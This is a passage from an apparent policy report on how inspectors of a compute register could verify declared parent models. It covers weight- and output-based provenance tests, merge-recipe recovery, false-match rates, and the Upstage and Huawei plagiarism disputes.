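Most of the people in the Hugging Face studies had no duty to declare anything, so the figures are no basis for predicting how many large developers would comply with such a duty. Large developers might declare more often than the people studied, because they keep records, employ lawyers and have more to lose from a fine. But they might also declare less often, because they have more to gain from hiding a parent model than a hobbyist, who has little reason to evade a compute limit when making an adapter.

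The studies also count models, but compute is what would matter for an agreement. Only 3 percent of the models in the 2026 collection had more than 100 downloads. If every hobbyist filled in the form perfectly and one large laboratory left out a seed checkpoint, the register would look almost complete by number of models but could still miss a great deal of compute. A register could also omit most of the models on Hugging Face and miss very little compute, provided it included the parents of the largest models.

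The Hugging Face data can show how a form fails in practice. People name the wrong ancestor, software records a temporary folder as the ancestor, and the form accepts placeholder text as an answer. Large companies use some of the same software and could make the same mistakes, so the remedies are useful however common deliberate omission is.

The Naver and Composer 2 cases are closer to what an agreement would regulate, but two known omissions are almost no evidence of how common the practice is. Other omissions may have gone undetected, and nobody has counted the companies that built on other models and declared it properly.

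Officials could learn the rate for large models only by auditing declarations, and a small sample would not be enough. Suppose an agreement covers 100 large models and five of the declarations omit a parent. If officials audit 50 at random and an audit always finds the omission, they have about a 3 percent chance of missing all five. If just one declaration is incomplete, they have a 50 percent chance of missing it, and it could be the declaration for the model that breaks the limit. With so few models, auditing them all would make more sense.

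## Comparing weights to test a declared parent

An auditor who can open the weight files of a new model and its declared parent can check whether one came from the other without relying on the developer's word. So much of the parent usually remains in the new model's weights that a program can confirm the relation within minutes. Developers may refuse to open the files, which a later section discusses. The outsiders who compared Naver's vision encoder with Alibaba's used the simplest method, the cosine similarity between two blocks of weights. That is enough if nobody has trained the copy for very long, changed its shape or shuffled its parts. Researchers have built other methods for copies that have been altered in these ways.

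### Why descent leaves traces

If two laboratories each train a model from scratch, the models' random starting weights are unrelated, and the cosine similarity between two lists of n such weights is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.0002 for a block of 26 million weights. Training on similar text makes the two models behave alike but hardly brings their weights closer, because the internal units of each model end up in their own arbitrary order.

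Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) found that the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B differ from those of its base model by about 9 percent of the size of the base's weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared the open model Mistral 7B with a copy rounded to 4 bits and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

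A model's random starting values can leave little trace in its trained weights. Ritch's measure of the distance between two models is an angle in radians, running from 0 for identical models to about 1.57, a right angle, for unrelated ones. Ritch applied it to two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that started from the same values and used nearly the same text. The distance was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, after 143,000. On this measure, the two models looked almost unrelated after 3 percent of their training.

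A descendant therefore inherits mostly the arrangement of weights its parent reached during pre-training. If the same is true of large models, this suits a register of compute, because the parents hardest to detect would be those that contributed very little compute.

### An exact test of independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the arbitrary order of units into a statistical test. The hypothesis they try to reject is that two models, X and Y, began from separate random values. A student and its teacher count as independent under this definition, and so do two models trained from different starting values on the same data. The basic test has three steps:

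1. Measure how similar the weights of X and Y are, position by position.
2. Shuffle X's internal units at random, moving their connections with them so that X still gives exactly the same answers, and measure again. Repeat this 99 times.
3. See where the original X ranks among the 100 scores.

If the models are independent, the order of X's units has nothing to do with the order of Y's, so the original is no more likely to come first than any of the shuffled copies. It would do so by luck once in 100 times. In general, if k of T shuffled copies are at least as similar to Y as the original is, then

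p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme for independent models. Nobody has to retrain anything to get this figure.

With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. It pairs each unit in X with a similar unit in Y and checks whether paired units hold the same position in both models. A layer has thousands of units, so the positions in independent models would almost never match by chance. The program then combines the results from all the layers.

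The tests covered 21 models with the Llama 7B design, which make 210 pairs, and clearly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

The figure for p is exact only if training treats all units alike, which standard training methods do. A method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would break this assumption, but Zhu and colleagues had to contrive that example. Only one of the two models has to meet the condition, so a company can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's claims about it. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a copy. A developer who fine-tunes a copy of X and then shuffles its units will pass as independent, even though shuffling doesn't change how the model behaves. The test also requires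 both models to have the same design.

Zhu and colleagues' second test does not need these conditions. In most current language models, two blocks of weights, called "gate" and "up", feed the same internal units. It is a plausible conjecture that anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both blocks in the same way to keep the model's answers from changing. The program runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units twice, first using the gate signals alone and then using the up signals alone. If the models are related, both pairings recover the same shuffle; otherwise, each pairing is due to chance and the two disagree.

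This test doesn't give an exact probability, but its output behaved like one. The values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 unrelated pairs, and were practically zero for every related pair. To imitate a developer trying hard to hide a model's parent, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced one of its layers with one they had trained from random values to do the same job. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, and the test still linked the model to Llama 2 every time.

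The second test can also compare single layers, which helps when a developer has reused only part of a model. Meta said it made two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the large model with every layer of the small ones and worked out which layers Meta had kept. They also identified which internal units had probably survived when Meta cut a layer from 14,336 units to 8,192. Using the faster version of the first test, they found that StripedHyena, which has a different design, probably shared its token table and some attention weights with Mistral 7B. Inspectors could use much the same method to check a declaration that a model reuses one component.

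### After heavy further training

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison designed for models that developers have trained much further, pruned or converted to another design. Every language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Using the tokens that both models share, the program works out which positions in the two models' lists correspond and which have flipped signs. It rearranges the first model's attention weights to match, compares them with the second model's layer by layer, and averages the results. The similarity measure doesn't change if somebody rotates or rescales the weights. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

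The test set had 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 unrelated pairs. The scores separated the two groups perfectly. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100, while most ordinary fine-tuned models scored above 99. Qwen2.5-Coder was a harder case because Alibaba had started from Qwen2.5 and trained it on 5.5 trillion more tokens. An older method, HuRef, could not distinguish that pair from unrelated models, but AWM put it 135 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. The weakest result was 12 standard deviations, for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had pruned heavily and then trained at length by distillation.

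Ninety unrelated pairs, all drawn from 20 models, are too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms, which the next section takes up. The labels may not be perfect either. When Ritch reran the test set with Spanner, a related pair came out closer than an unrelated one 99.1 percent of the time, and Spanner missed two pairs altogether. One was Llama 3.2 1B and its parent. The other was an Nvidia reasoning model that the test set lists as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, although its own model card names a different parent with 1.5 billion weights. (Zeng and colleagues' code uses another model in its place, so the mistake may be only in their documentation.)

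Spanner is less sensitive than AWM after long training, but it works on models that split text into tokens differently, and it is much cheaper for comparing many models. It condenses each model once into a short summary and then compares the summaries. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with each other would take about 17 hours and cost about $30, not counting downloads. AWM would take 86 days and cost about $3,700. A register's staff could use Spanner to compare each new model with their whole reference library of known models, and keep AWM for declared parents and doubtful cases.

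Ritch also checked the parents that owners had declared for 101 models on Hugging Face. Two of the models showed no detectable relation to the parent named. Another 11 were related to the named parent but matched some other model more closely, in ten cases much more closely. Eight of these came from one project and named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, though they were more than 70 times closer to its base version. Ritch does not call any of the labels wrong. Naming the wrong version of Qwen would make little difference to a compute total. The 101 models are not a random sample of Hugging Face, but they are some evidence that when people do declare a parent, the declaration is usually at least roughly true.

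### Comparing answers instead of weights

Many companies offer a model only as an online service, so outsiders can send it questions but can't see its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, showed that testers can often identify a parent from a model's answers alone. Their program sends the same random snippets of text to the new model and to a possible parent and counts how often both continue with the same token. It repeats the comparison with control models known not to be ancestors. It reports a parent only if the new model agrees with that candidate significantly more often than with every control.

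Suppose the new model agrees with its declared parent on 600 of 1,000 snippets and with the closest control on 400. The sampling error on this difference is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be luck. If the closest control had agreed on 590, the gap would have been only 1 point, and the test would not have confirmed the parent.

Nikolić and colleagues used two collections from Hugging Face with more than 600 models. With 3,000 snippets per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents the program reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). The researchers' hardware limited them to models of at most 4 billion weights. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on a set that included models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The test found 146 of 160 true pairs and wrongly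 flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, precision fell to 55 percent in one collection and below 10 percent in the other, which contained many specialised models. A medical model will agree with any other medical model more often than with a general one, so without medical controls, a shared subject can look like shared ancestry.

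A model's answers are also less direct evidence of ancestry than its weights. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the first Llama model's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Code Llama was built from Llama 2 and Meta had trained the first Llama separately. Ritch compared many kinds of relation using both Spanner and PhyloLM, an earlier method based on outputs. The two methods measure distance on different scales, so distances can only be compared within a column.

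| Relation between two models | Pairs | Median weight distance | Median output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and a parent | 32 | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Model and parent after long further training | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Model pruned and then distilled, and its parent | 2 | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Student and teacher | 4 (weights), 7 (outputs) | 1.568 | 0.987 |
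| Unrelated, same laboratory | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

The two methods are useful together because they fail in different cases. Long further training raised the weight distance most of the way to its maximum, but the models still gave similar answers. Distillation, as expected, left no trace in the weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026) found the same in *Training Leaves Traces* with another weight-based method, which distinguished true descendants of small models from distilled ones without error.

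The table doesn't support treating similar outputs with unrelated weights as a sure sign of distillation. Students resembled their teachers less than unrelated models from the same laboratory resembled each other, though the student figure comes from only seven pairs and could easily be wrong. Inspectors who found similar outputs with unrelated weights would have a reason to ask the developer about it, but not much more.

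### Which model came first

The similarity score between two models is the same in both directions, so it does not show which developer copied from the other. The dates in a register would often make this clear, since a model registered in March can't descend from one trained in June. But a company could register an old model late, and two companies could each accuse the other of copying.

Horwitz and colleagues, whose count of model cards came up earlier, tried to recover whole family trees from weights. Their program groups models whose weights are close, links near neighbours and then works out the direction of each link from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

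kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

where w is each weight in turn and μ is their average. Ten weights, half of them 1 and half −1, have a kurtosis of 1. If eight are 0 and the other two are 2 and −2, the kurtosis is 5. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during broad pre-training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. Of two neighbouring fine-tuned models, the one with fewer extreme values is therefore probably the child. For broad training the rule is reversed, so the program has to be told which sort of training each model had.

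The program correctly placed and directed 94 to 100 percent of the links in sets of 105 image models when all the models in a set used the same kind of fine-tuning. The figure was lower when some used adapters and others full fine-tuning (the paper gives both 83 and 90 percent). The program also reconstructed the published history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake: it identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, but the two are siblings.

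The same group later mapped far more of Hugging Face in its Model Atlas project. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the project fills in missing links by combining distances between weights with assumptions about how model families are usually structured. The group had to inspect the largest families by hand to supply missing information, and it left undocumented merges and distillation as unsolved problems.

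Kurtosis was a poor guide to which of two language models was the parent. When Li and colleagues tried it on 160 parent-child pairs, it gave the right answer 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They reached 95.3 percent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

An example with two weights per model shows why. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two fine-tuned children are at (4, 0) and (0, 4). From the parent, the directions to the children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the child at (4, 0), the directions to the parent and the other child are fairly similar, with a cosine of about 0.71, because the path to the sibling runs partly back towards the parent. The program therefore measures the cosine from each of the two models and picks the one with the lower value as the parent. In the real models, the average cosine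 was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. When Li and colleagues averaged over every available witness, accuracy rose to 99.4 percent.

The method fails mainly when the witness has changed much more than the child, or when the two have changed in nearly the same way. Most of the families in the test were also simple, with one base model and its direct descendants. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from owners' declarations on Hugging Face, so they assumed the accuracy of the kind of record that the people running a register would want to check.

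### Testing a declared merge

Merges need a different approach, because every parent of a merge is likely to resemble it. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between one merged model and its three parents. All three parents were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, so another Mistral descendant that was not used in the merge would probably have scored almost as high. A developer could declare any two of the three parents and still pass the test.

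Inspectors can learn more by working with the differences between the models and their common seed. If S is the seed and P₁ and P₂ are the declared parents, then the merged model M should satisfy

M = S + α₁(P₁ − S) + α₂(P₂ − S) + r

The multipliers α₁ and α₂ measure how much of each parent's change went into the merge, and r is the remainder. Least squares, a standard calculation, finds the multipliers that make r as small as possible. Each additional parent adds a term.

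Suppose a model has only three weights, with the seed at (0, 0, 0) and the declared parents at (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). If the merged model is at (2, 2, 0), multipliers of ½ and ½ fit exactly. If it is at (2, 2, 3), the best multipliers are still ½ and ½, but they leave a remainder of (0, 0, 3). No mixture of the declared parents could have changed the third weight, so either there was an undeclared parent, such as one at (0, 0, 6) with a multiplier of ½, or somebody trained the model further after merging it. A model at (1, 3, 0) would leave no remainder but would need multipliers of ¼ and ¾, which would contradict a declaration of a plain average.

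The same calculation could expose the omission described in the previous section, where a developer averages A, B and C but declares only A and B. Suppose training moved all three the same distance from the seed, in directions at right angles to each other, which is close to what Li and colleagues found for most fine-tuned models. If M were the average of A and B alone, the inspectors would get multipliers of ½ each. With C included, they would get ⅓ each, and the remainder would make up a third of the squared distance between M and the seed.

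A careful cheat would declare multipliers of ⅓ and attribute the remainder to further training. The inspectors could then add other descendants of the seed to the calculation, one at a time. The remainder would disappear when they added C, but they can add C only if they have a copy of it.

Knowing the seed also helps, which is another reason to have a field for it. Without the seed, the calculation has to use the parents' full weights, which are almost identical, so tiny errors produce very different multipliers. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this by requiring the multipliers, including the seed's share, to add up to 1. This is equivalent to working with differences between weights, and one of the parents can stand in for a missing seed.

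They appear to be the first to have recovered published merge recipes this way. Their tool reads a sample of weights from the same positions in every model, some 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. They tried it on three real models:

- **NeuralPipe-7B** is a merge of two models in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The tool recovered the published proportions for the attention weights almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 and a largest error of 0.048.
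- **Monarch-7B** is a merge of three models with published multipliers of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.
- **AlphaMonarch-7B** descends from Monarch alone. With Monarch among the candidates, the tool gave it a multiplier of 1.000 and the others almost nothing. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch out and offered only older ancestors, one grandparent received 0.44.

The last result matters most for a register, because a developer who declared the grandparents and left out the parent would get multipliers that looked like a recipe. But the size of the remainder should make inspectors suspicious, and it is the reason the tool did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge.

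The tool also did not identify Monarch as a merge, although it is one. The tool checks how much smaller the remainder becomes when it uses a mixture instead of the best single parent. An exact merge removes nearly all of the remainder, and a merge with some fine-tuning afterwards removes about 40 percent. A fine-tuned model that is not a merge can still show a reduction of about 25 percent by chance, so Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 30 percent. NeuralPipe's reduction was 78 percent. Monarch's was only 22 percent, largely because of how its maker had merged it.

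Several common methods interfere with the calculation:

| Merging method | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| SLERP, which blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line | Very small, because models from one seed are so close together |
| Different proportions in different layers | Inspectors must fit each layer separately |
| TIES, which settles conflicts between parents weight by weight | Leaves a remainder |
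| DARE, which drops some of each parent's changes at random and enlarges the rest | Leaves a remainder, sometimes a very large one |
| Stacking layers from several models | The calculation fails until inspectors work out where each layer came from |
| Aligning and merging models with no common seed | The calculation fails unless inspectors know how the developer rearranged the units |

Of the merging methods that keep the model's shape, DARE, which Monarch's maker combined with TIES, causes the most difficulty for this test. It drops a fraction p of a parent's changes and enlarges the others to compensate, which adds random noise whose squared size is p/(1 − p) times that of the changes. For Monarch p was 0.4, so this ratio was about two thirds. At p = 0.9 it would be nine. Ritch measured a distance of about 0.8 between a merge of that kind and each of its parents, compared with 0.14 to 0.15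 for a plain average. The noise tends to cancel out over millions of weights, which is why the multipliers for Monarch still came out right, but it could hide a small undeclared parent. If the developer had to register the method and the random numbers it used, inspectors could repeat the merge and compare the result.

The evidence on merges of unrelated models is thinner. Horwitz and colleagues averaged three image models in pairs, fine-tuned the results, and identified both parents every time by cosine similarity. Every merge was an equal average, but the similarities were uneven (0.98 and 0.19 in one case), so a low similarity doesn't mean that a parent contributed little. Some models described as merges contain only one parent's weights. FuseLLM's developers trained Llama 2 to imitate the combined predictions of itself and two other models. *AttnDiff* reports that FuseLLM's cosine similarity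 was 0.9997 with Llama 2 and close to zero with the other two. A register should list those two as distillation teachers, but comparing weights would not confirm that role.

### A confirmed parent can still leave others out

When a declared parent passes one of these tests, inspectors can be confident that the two models are related, but not that they are related in the way declared. The new model might be a sibling or grandchild of the supposed parent. Tests of which model was derived from the other, and comparisons with near relatives, can narrow down the possibilities, but only among models that the inspectors have.

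Nearly all of these methods will expose a developer who names an unrelated model, but they can miss an omitted intermediate model. Suppose a company takes the seed S, trains it with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to make an unregistered checkpoint X, and fine-tunes X to make its product. It declares S as the direct parent and reports only the compute for the fine-tuning. The product does descend from S, so the declared parent passes the test.

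The distance between the product and S might seem too large for a little fine-tuning to explain. In Pythia-410M, Ritch found that the squared distance between a checkpoint and the finished model rose almost exactly in line with the sum of the learning rates of the steps between them. But that was one small model, and a high learning rate can move weights a long way with little compute. Inspectors could use a large distance to justify asking for the training records. From the two files alone, they could confirm that S was an ancestor, but not that X had ever existed.

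## What weight comparison misses, and how it can accuse wrongly

Inspectors cannot match a new model to a parent they have never seen. Their reference library would hold published models and whatever developers had handed over, but it would lack any checkpoint that a company had kept private or shared only with a few partners. Such a checkpoint could account for most of the compute used to build a new model.

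Some programs make this gap easy to overlook because they always return an answer. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates a signature from the weights in each layer of a model, then picks the known base model with the most similar signature. If the true base is not among the known models, the program picks the next closest. It would pick a base even for a model trained from random weights. A register's software would need to report no match when the best score fell below a set minimum.

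Inspectors can sometimes infer that a parent model is missing from the library by comparing its descendants. Suppose two companies train copies of the same unregistered model, and both declare that they started from random weights. The two finished models match each other, so at least one declaration is probably false. If a company made only one model from a hidden checkpoint, inspectors would have no such match to find.

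Distillation copies no weights, so a better library would not help inspectors detect it. Comparing answers is a poor substitute for comparing weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) points out that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. Unusual knowledge is better evidence. The paper mentions a dispute over the models Llama3-V and MiniCPM in which the telling questions asked for the modern equivalents of rare characters on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which few unrelated models would be likely to know.

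Deliberate alteration of a model can also weaken some tests, so the lack of a match does not prove that a model is independent.

### Related, but not as parent and child

Two models may match because they share an ancestor rather than because one was built from the other. Li and colleagues tried to tell parent-child pairs from siblings with their witness method. In a parent-child pair, the cosine is low when measured from the parent, but in a sibling pair it is high from both models. Their program therefore classifies a pair as siblings if the lower of the two values is above a cut-off. It averaged 82.4 percent accuracy across the two kinds of pair, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it mislabels roughly one pair in six.

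This mistake may not matter much for a compute total. In the earlier example, seed S took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and models A and B each added 10^23. If officials mistook A for B's parent, they would put B's total at 8 × 10^23 instead of 7 × 10^23. But they would also be wrongly accusing B's developer of using a competitor's model, which could matter a great deal to the developer.

Two models can even match without sharing any training. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting values and two bodies of text. Their program matched models with the same starting values but found no significant match between models that shared only the text, which is reassuring for developers who use the same public data as everybody else. Random starting values take almost no compute to generate, so models that share only these have no training compute in common. Ritch's measure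 found hardly any trace of a shared start in Pythia-410M, but a more sensitive test can find one. Inspectors using such a test would have to rule out shared starting values as the explanation for a match before adding anything to a model's total.

### The accusation against Upstage

On 30 December 2025 the Korean company Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights that it had entered in the government contest described earlier. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8 percent similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the contest's rule about training from scratch. The ministry was due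 to eliminate a team in January.

LayerNorm keeps the signals inside a model at a steady size. It includes a list of multipliers, one for each internal channel, which normally start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training. Lists of positive numbers of similar size always point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high whether or not their patterns match. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though the first is low where the second is high. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, gives −1, the score for exactly opposite patterns.

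For two long, unrelated lists with the same relative spread, the cosine is roughly

cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation divided by the average. If the multipliers typically vary by 18 percent around their average, v is 0.18 and the cosine is about 0.97. That is close to the figure Ko reported, and it requires no copying at all.

Upstage replied on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. Kim Sung-hoon, its chief executive, compared Ko's method to opening two English dictionaries and remarking that their contents were similar. Upstage had recalculated the similarity using Pearson correlation and found that the patterns did not match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim also said that only about 41 percent of the 196,000 entries in Solar's vocabulary appeared in the other model's, whereas related tokenizers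 usually share more than 70 percent.

Ko's figure covered only the LayerNorm multipliers, which make up about 0.0004 percent of Solar's weights. This did not show, as Kim said it did, that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. KoreaTechDesk then misreported 0.0004 percent as the share of weights that matched.

Upstage's training records were more persuasive. The company showed logs and checkpoints from about three months of training, in which the model's error started high and fell gradually while its test scores rose. A model that gives equal probability to each of 196,000 tokens has an error of ln(196,000), or about 12.2, on the usual scale. A model that starts with another model's trained weights would normally begin with a much lower error.

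Ko deleted the original report and instead made the narrower claim that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code. Upstage denied this too, saying that such code was not public. Ko then apologised for "raising suspicions without rigorous verification" and accepted that the cosine similarity of these layers could not settle whether the models shared weights. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* dates the apology to 2 January, and Asia Business Daily dates it to 3 January.

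The best explanation of the mistake came from Ko's own company, Sionic AI. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added the comparisons that the first analysis had lacked. One was with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model with the same number of channels. Another was between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which its developers had openly fine-tuned from GLM. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine in each pair.

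| Pair | Known relation | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | About 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | About 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and child | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |

All four pairs look related by cosine similarity, but only the real parent and child look related by Pearson correlation. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions, so position made almost no difference.

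A similarity score means little unless it is compared with the scores of unrelated models and real descendants. The unrelated models should have a similar design to the suspected model, because a shared design can raise the score by itself. Ko could have made both comparisons with public models before posting. The corrected score does not prove that Solar is independent; the main evidence for that is Upstage's training records. Sionic AI itself warned that the LayerNorm multipliers were too small a part of the model to decide the matter, and recommended methods that use more of the weights.

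### The accusation against Huawei

A similar accusation against Huawei in July 2025 ended less clearly. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its 72 billion weights for each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B, that is, by copying its weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training the result further. Zhang (2025) reported that the unnamed person behind the post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

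*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple fingerprint. The researchers calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for each of four blocks of attention weights in each layer. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. To compare two models, the researchers rescaled the curves, stretched the shorter ones if the models had different numbers of layers, and correlated them. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

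Yoon and colleagues, unlike Ko, reported other models' scores. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves hardly changed from parent to child in several models with known parents, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar feed-forward weights, which make up most of the rest of each layer.

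Even so, an average of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attributed the family's range to natural variation among models that share training methods. If so, similar methods can produce nearly the same score as the one they treated as proof of copying. It would still be surprising if Huawei and Alibaba had independently used such similar methods. The fingerprint also reduces billions of weights to four short curves, so it can't show whether individual units in one model correspond to units in the other.

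Huawei's research division denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). As reported, the statement included no training logs or early checkpoints like those Upstage later showed. The accusers' GitHub analysis was deleted, but an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

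Two other pieces of evidence pointed towards Qwen. The accusers found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had followed open-source practice and marked the components it used. Reusing code would not show that Huawei had reused weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, also records a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. The claim would matter if documents supported it, but by itself it is only an allegation.

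Both sides can cite later research. Zhang and Goldstein tested several methods on a public benchmark, and the accusers' fingerprint classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly, which makes it a much better test than the cosine of LayerNorm multipliers. But Zhang and Goldstein also included Pangu among 25 models in a separate comparison, and they still list its origin as unclear.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, are more critical of the fingerprint. They found that its scores for pairs of models with independent origins overlapped with those for pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is only an indirect objection to the claim about Pangu, because the fingerprint still gave high scores to pairs that shared a base model.

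Chen and colleagues wanted a method that would recognise models from the same series, and they criticise AWM for giving pairs of such models low scores. For a register of compute, low scores may be correct, because two models in a series can share a design and a training recipe without either having inherited weights from the other. Chen and colleagues designed their own measure to give these pairs higher scores, which would help identify a model's maker but could mislead officials adding up compute.

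The public evidence does not settle whether Huawei started from Qwen's weights, although the accusation is better supported than Ko's was. Both models' weights are public, so researchers can investigate further by testing whether the models' units correspond, as Zhu and colleagues did for other pairs. Huawei could also let independent experts examine its early checkpoints.

### Searching a thousand models for undeclared parents

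A test that is reliable for one pair of models can produce many false accusations when officials apply it to a whole library. A set of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 models make 499,500. Suppose that 1,000 of these pairs are related, and that the test detects 85 percent of them but wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the other 498,500. It would produce 850 true matches and about 500 false ones, so about 37 percent of all matches would be wrong.

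Applied to the same imaginary library, published results for two real tests give very different shares of wrong matches, one lower than in the example and one much higher:

| Test | Share of related pairs found | False-match rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 85% | 0.1% | 850 | About 500 | 37% |
| Comparison of answers, as run by Li and colleagues | 91% | 0.04% | About 910 | About 210 | 19% |
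| The fingerprint used against Huawei, at a 1% false-match rate | 99% | 1% | About 990 | About 5,000 | 83% |

The last row shows that an accuracy above 99 percent is little reassurance when nearly all the pairs are unrelated. The row is not a prediction, because officials could choose a stricter cut-off than the one used for the benchmark figure.

The second row is uncertain because it depends on a single false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2 percent, which would mean about 1,000 false matches. AWM's rate is even less certain. Zeng and colleagues found no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs, but a test with a false-match rate of 3 percent would also produce none in 90 pairs about one time in 15. A 3 percent rate would mean about 15,000 false matches in the library. The large gap between AWM's scores for related and unrelated pairs suggests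 that the real figure is far lower.

A test with valid p-values avoids much of this guesswork. If two models are independent, the chance of a p-value below 0.001 is at most 0.1 percent, so officials can set the false-match rate themselves. To keep the chance of any false match in the whole library to at most 1 percent, they would divide 0.01 by the number of pairs, 499,500, and count only p-values below about 2 × 10^-8 as matches. With the basic shuffling test described earlier, this would take about 50 million shuffles per pair.

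Faster methods give much smaller values. Zhang and Goldstein's program rotates one model's table of tokens to fit the other's, then scores how nearly the rotation amounts to a simple reordering of the model's n channels. The score c can be at most n. The program keeps the best of n! possible orders, so it has to allow for having had that many chances:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

With 4,096 channels, c has to exceed about 245 for the match to be meaningful. For Llama 3.1 8B and its pruned descendant Llama 3.2 1B, the p-value was about 10^-6,918. A cut-off of 2 × 10^-8 would miss few pairs that clear. The formula is an approximation, and it tests only whether the models had separate random starts. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't show which model came first, or that either inherited any compute.

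Officials can still set a stricter cut-off for scores that come without a p-value. Suppose a higher cut-off reduced the share of related pairs found from 85 to 80 percent and the false-match rate from 0.1 to 0.001 percent. Officials would lose 50 true matches, but false matches would fall from 500 to about five. They would need a very large set of unrelated pairs to confirm such a low rate.

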